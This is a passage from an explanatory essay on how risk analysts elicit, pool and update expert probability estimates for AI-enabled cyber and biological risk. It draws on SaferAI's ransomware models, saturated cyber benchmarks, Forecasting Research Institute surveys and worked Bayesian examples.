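The highest Cybench level in SaferAI's models is a task ranked 38th of 42. When the modelers ran their simulations in October 2025, the best AI they used for this benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic tried. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks in its version of the test in each of ten trials. The company concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most capable models.

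The experts' answers for the top level don't strictly apply to an AI that gets a perfect score. Their answers were about an AI that usually fails at anything harder than that level, while a perfect score shows only that the AI's limit is somewhere above the test. An AI just beyond the top level and one far beyond it would both almost certainly get 100%, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is about 1 and the analyst can't use the score to choose between them.

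An analyst who uses only Cybench would miss the results of other tests, which still showed differences between models. On CyberGym, in which an AI has to reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Anthropic also describes outside tests in which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. It could not complete a different simulation, which involved industrial control systems.

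Models with equal scores near the top of a benchmark can also differ in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is weak evidence of equal ability if both models are close to the maximum. The UK's AI Security Institute has a similar difficulty estimating the longest tasks that models can complete. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the upper error bars for both models are large because the test set has no tasks longer than 12 hours and both models succeed at nearly all of its longest ones.

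Testers are already building replacements. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a benchmark that the testing company Irregular released in June 2026, which measures skills such as running code on a remote machine and reaching a restricted network. Adding it to SaferAI's models would require a new round of elicitation, since an analyst can't tell from the experts' answers about Cybench what they would infer from a different test. In the meantime, the latest scores on the two existing benchmarks may come from different AIs. An analyst might combine a perfect Cybench score from 2026 with a BountyBench score from 2025, even though no single AI had both scores.

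In comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the project, its researchers say that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach. Some experts had said that a task was not really relevant to the attack step they had to estimate. The researchers are working on adding simulated networks, transcripts of what AI systems do, and incident trackers.

### The cost of asking in advance

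The ransomware model has ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, and a written reason. Each expert therefore had to give 200 numbers in each of two rounds. To limit the work, the modelers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Murray and colleagues still estimated that a single model required up to a month of part-time work. Nine of the 43 experts they approached for the cyber study took part.

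For the other eight models, five simulated experts replaced the human ones. Each was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with a different professional background. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. They also sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though their instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues describe the numerical results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them.

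### What the models cannot learn from incidents

Suppose investigators report that criminals used an AI to break into a company and steal passwords, but not what happened next. An analyst cannot use the cyber models to revise the probability that the criminals then moved through the company's network, because the experts gave each step's probability only for cases where the previous step had succeeded and the AI had reached a certain level. Those probabilities are enough to calculate how often whole attacks succeed, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the models' network does not support "arbitrary inference", such as finding the probability of success in one step given success in another.

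Incidents haven't provided much of a check on the results either. The method paper says that reports of AI incidents are too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and that the shortage of data on actual harm makes the models hard to validate. Murray and colleagues suggest one possible test. A ransomware model predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt data, and the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. But it would be hard to attribute the increase to a particular level of AI, because AI capabilities and attack rates are both constantly changing.

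An analyst with a reliable count of successful attacks could still update the model's total. Each simulation run implies an annual number of successes, so the analyst can weight each run by the Poisson probability of the actual count given that number. The order of pooling and updating then depends on how the code rescales these weights. Rescaling them across all the runs together gives more influence to experts who predicted the count well, as in pool-then-update. Rescaling them within each expert's runs keeps every expert's total weight at one ninth, which is update-then-pool. An analyst who uses standard software for reweighting simulations might pool first without realizing it.

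### Asking the experts again

Re-elicitation lets experts respond to what happened, including details that nobody had thought to ask about. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that combined re-elicitation with conditional elicitation. The non-profit Active Site was running a randomized trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with biology laboratory work. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted them and said how the results would affect the overall risk from biology. The institute repeated the survey once the forecasters knew the results.

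LLMs were less useful than most of the forecasters had expected. The comparison group, which had only the internet, also did worse than expected. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed at three core tasks, and 7% did. A question such as "What if LLMs make no difference?" would not have covered the comparison group's low success rate. A forecaster might conclude from that result that laboratory work is harder for novices than they had thought, with or without AI, and lower their estimate of the risk.

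Surveying the same forecasters before and after an evaluation can also test their conditional answers. If a forecaster said a certain result would lower their risk estimate by a fifth, but then halved the estimate when that result arrived, either the conditional answer was poor or something else changed the forecaster's mind. A longer gap between the surveys makes it harder to tell which, because more news of other kinds arrives in the meantime.

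An earlier study by the institute shows that a conditional question needs to specify its condition carefully. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if LLMs had certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts considered thirteen such scenarios.

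Suppose one expert gave both of those figures for the same year. The overall risk must be at least the probability that LLMs have the capability multiplied by the risk if they do:

$$0.3\% \geq P(\text{capability}) \times 1.5\%$$

The expert could therefore give the capability a probability of at most 20%. Someone who thought LLMs already had it should have given 1.5% as the overall risk. Neither point holds if the expert took "baseline" to mean a world without the capability, as in SaferAI's models. The analyst needs to know which meaning the expert intended. The analyst can pool and update the 0.3% as a prior if it is the expert's overall risk, but still has to ask how probable the capability is if the figure assumes the capability is absent.

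LLMs may already have been close to meeting the condition. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and o3 did better than 94% of them in direct comparisons. But these experts were tested as individuals, and the condition in the forecasting study was matching a top team, so an analyst would need a comparison with such a team before replacing 0.3% with 1.5%.

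Even an exact match might not justify the change. An expert who expected the capability years later may have assumed that screening of DNA orders would have improved by then, or that AI would have gained many other abilities too. The right answer would then be different if the same test result came earlier. A conditional question should therefore give a date as well as a score, and the analyst should ask the experts again if the result arrives much earlier or later than that date.

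### How people revise their answers

External Bayesianity assumes that experts follow Bayes' rule, but people often don't. In an experiment from the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards described two bags of chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue and the other with 300 red and 700 blue. Someone draws 12 chips with replacement from one of the bags and gets eight red and four blue. The likelihood ratio is $(7/3)^4$, or about 30, so the probability that it is the mostly red bag is 97%. People typically said between 70% and 80%. Someone who answers 75% is treating a likelihood ratio of 30 as if it were 3.

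People tend to make the opposite mistake with weak evidence. The economists Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found in experiments, and in data from betting and financial markets, that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones.

SaferAI's study gives some reason to expect similar trouble among specialists. One expert gave the same estimate for every task on a benchmark, as if the score contained no information about the factor being estimated. Another gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking it into account. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

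In the running example, with priors of 1% and 30% and a likelihood ratio of 9, such errors separate the two orders even under a logarithmic pool:

| How the experts treat the failed test | A's new answer | B's new answer | Pool of the new answers | Pooled prior, updated by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both as a ratio of 9 | 8.3% | 79.4% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Both as a ratio of 3 | 2.9% | 56.3% | 16.5% | 37.2% |
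| A as 3, B as 9 | 2.9% | 79.4% | 25.5% | 37.2% |
| Both as a ratio of 27 | 21.4% | 92.0% | 64.0% | 37.2% |

The logarithmic pool averages the experts' errors along with their opinions. If both experts mistakenly use a likelihood ratio of 3 for the test result, the pool of their updated probabilities also reflects a ratio of 3, while the analyst who updates the pooled prior uses 9. External Bayesianity doesn't guarantee that the two methods agree when the experts and the analyst use different ratios.

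Frequent re-elicitation can make over-reaction worse. Suppose ten minor results come in, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Together they should raise the pooled probability of H from 6.2% to 14.6%. If the experts revise their answers after each result and treat its likelihood ratio as 1.3, the pooled probability rises to 47.6%. An analyst can reduce this risk by saving up small results and presenting them together.

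Experts who depart from the calculated answer may still be right. A may have tripled the odds instead of multiplying them by nine because A learned something about how the developers ran the test. The analyst cannot tell from A's two answers, 1% before the test result and 2.9% after, whether A under-reacted or had a good reason to discount the result.

### Asking for more in the first round

The analyst can prepare for this by collecting more numbers before the result is known. For a yes/no hypothesis, each expert would give a prior, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and the overall probability of the evidence, $P_i(E)$. The last number follows from the other three, so the analyst can use it as a check. If expert A gives a prior of 1% and likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, A's probability of a failed test should be 10.8%. If A says 30%, that would fit a prior of 25% with the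 same likelihoods, and the analyst can ask A to reconsider before the test.

When A gives a second answer, the analyst can compare it with the 8.3% that A's own numbers imply. If A says 2.9% because the test questions had leaked, the analyst should tell the other experts about the leak so they can reconsider their likelihoods too. If A can't explain the difference, the analyst has grounds for using 8.3%.

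In models like SaferAI's, the experts already give their posteriors for each level, so only the probabilities of the levels are missing. Five tasks divide the possible results into six bands, from an AI that cannot solve the easiest task to one that can solve the hardest. The six probabilities add up to one, so an expert needs to supply only five per benchmark, or ten for two benchmarks, which is little extra work after 50 estimates. Updating on both scores together takes more work. Because the scores are related, an expert has to consider all 36 combinations of bands, which requires 35 numbers unless the experts accept some simplifying assumption.

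These probabilities allow a check on the conditional answers as well. Suppose Expert 1 in the small example gives the easy, medium and hard levels probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. The overall probability that an attack succeeds should then be

$$0.70 \times 10\% + 0.25 \times 15\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 11.75\%$$

If Expert 1 had separately put it at 30%, something would have to change, since none of the conditional answers is above 20%.

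The main difficulty is making the questions precise. To forecast a score, an expert has to know which AI will be tested and when, how many attempts it gets and which tasks count. These details vary. Anthropic ran 37 Cybench tasks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 35 on Mythos Preview, and the BountyBench test allowed three attempts, while SaferAI's models assume one. Without agreed rules, two experts could give different probabilities for a score only because they imagined different tests.

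Experts on cyberattacks may also be poor at forecasting AI benchmarks. If the analyst pools linearly before updating, a bad forecast of the score reduces an expert's influence on every factor, including those the expert knows best. In the small example, Expert 2 has eight times Expert 1's weight after one result. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament gives little support for a shift of that size. The analyst can still collect the probabilities and use them only to check the experts' answers.

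The analyst can save effort by first finding the levels at which the experts' conditional answers differ. In the small example, both experts give 10% for an AI that solves only easy tasks, so if the AI turns out to be at that level, the probabilities they gave to that result cannot affect the pooled answer. The extra questions are most useful for the hard level, where the experts' answers are 50 percentage points apart.

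Some evidence is too unexpected for analysts to have prepared questions about it, as was probably true of the break-ins that Anthropic discovered in July 2026. The analyst then has to ask for likelihoods after the event, when experts may overestimate how predictable it was. It helps to ask how much more probable the event would be under one hypothesis than under the other, because an expert who exaggerates both probabilities by the same factor still gives the right ratio. This ratio is enough for updating each expert's answer or for a logarithmic pool, but reweighting the experts in a linear pool requires the probabilities themselves.
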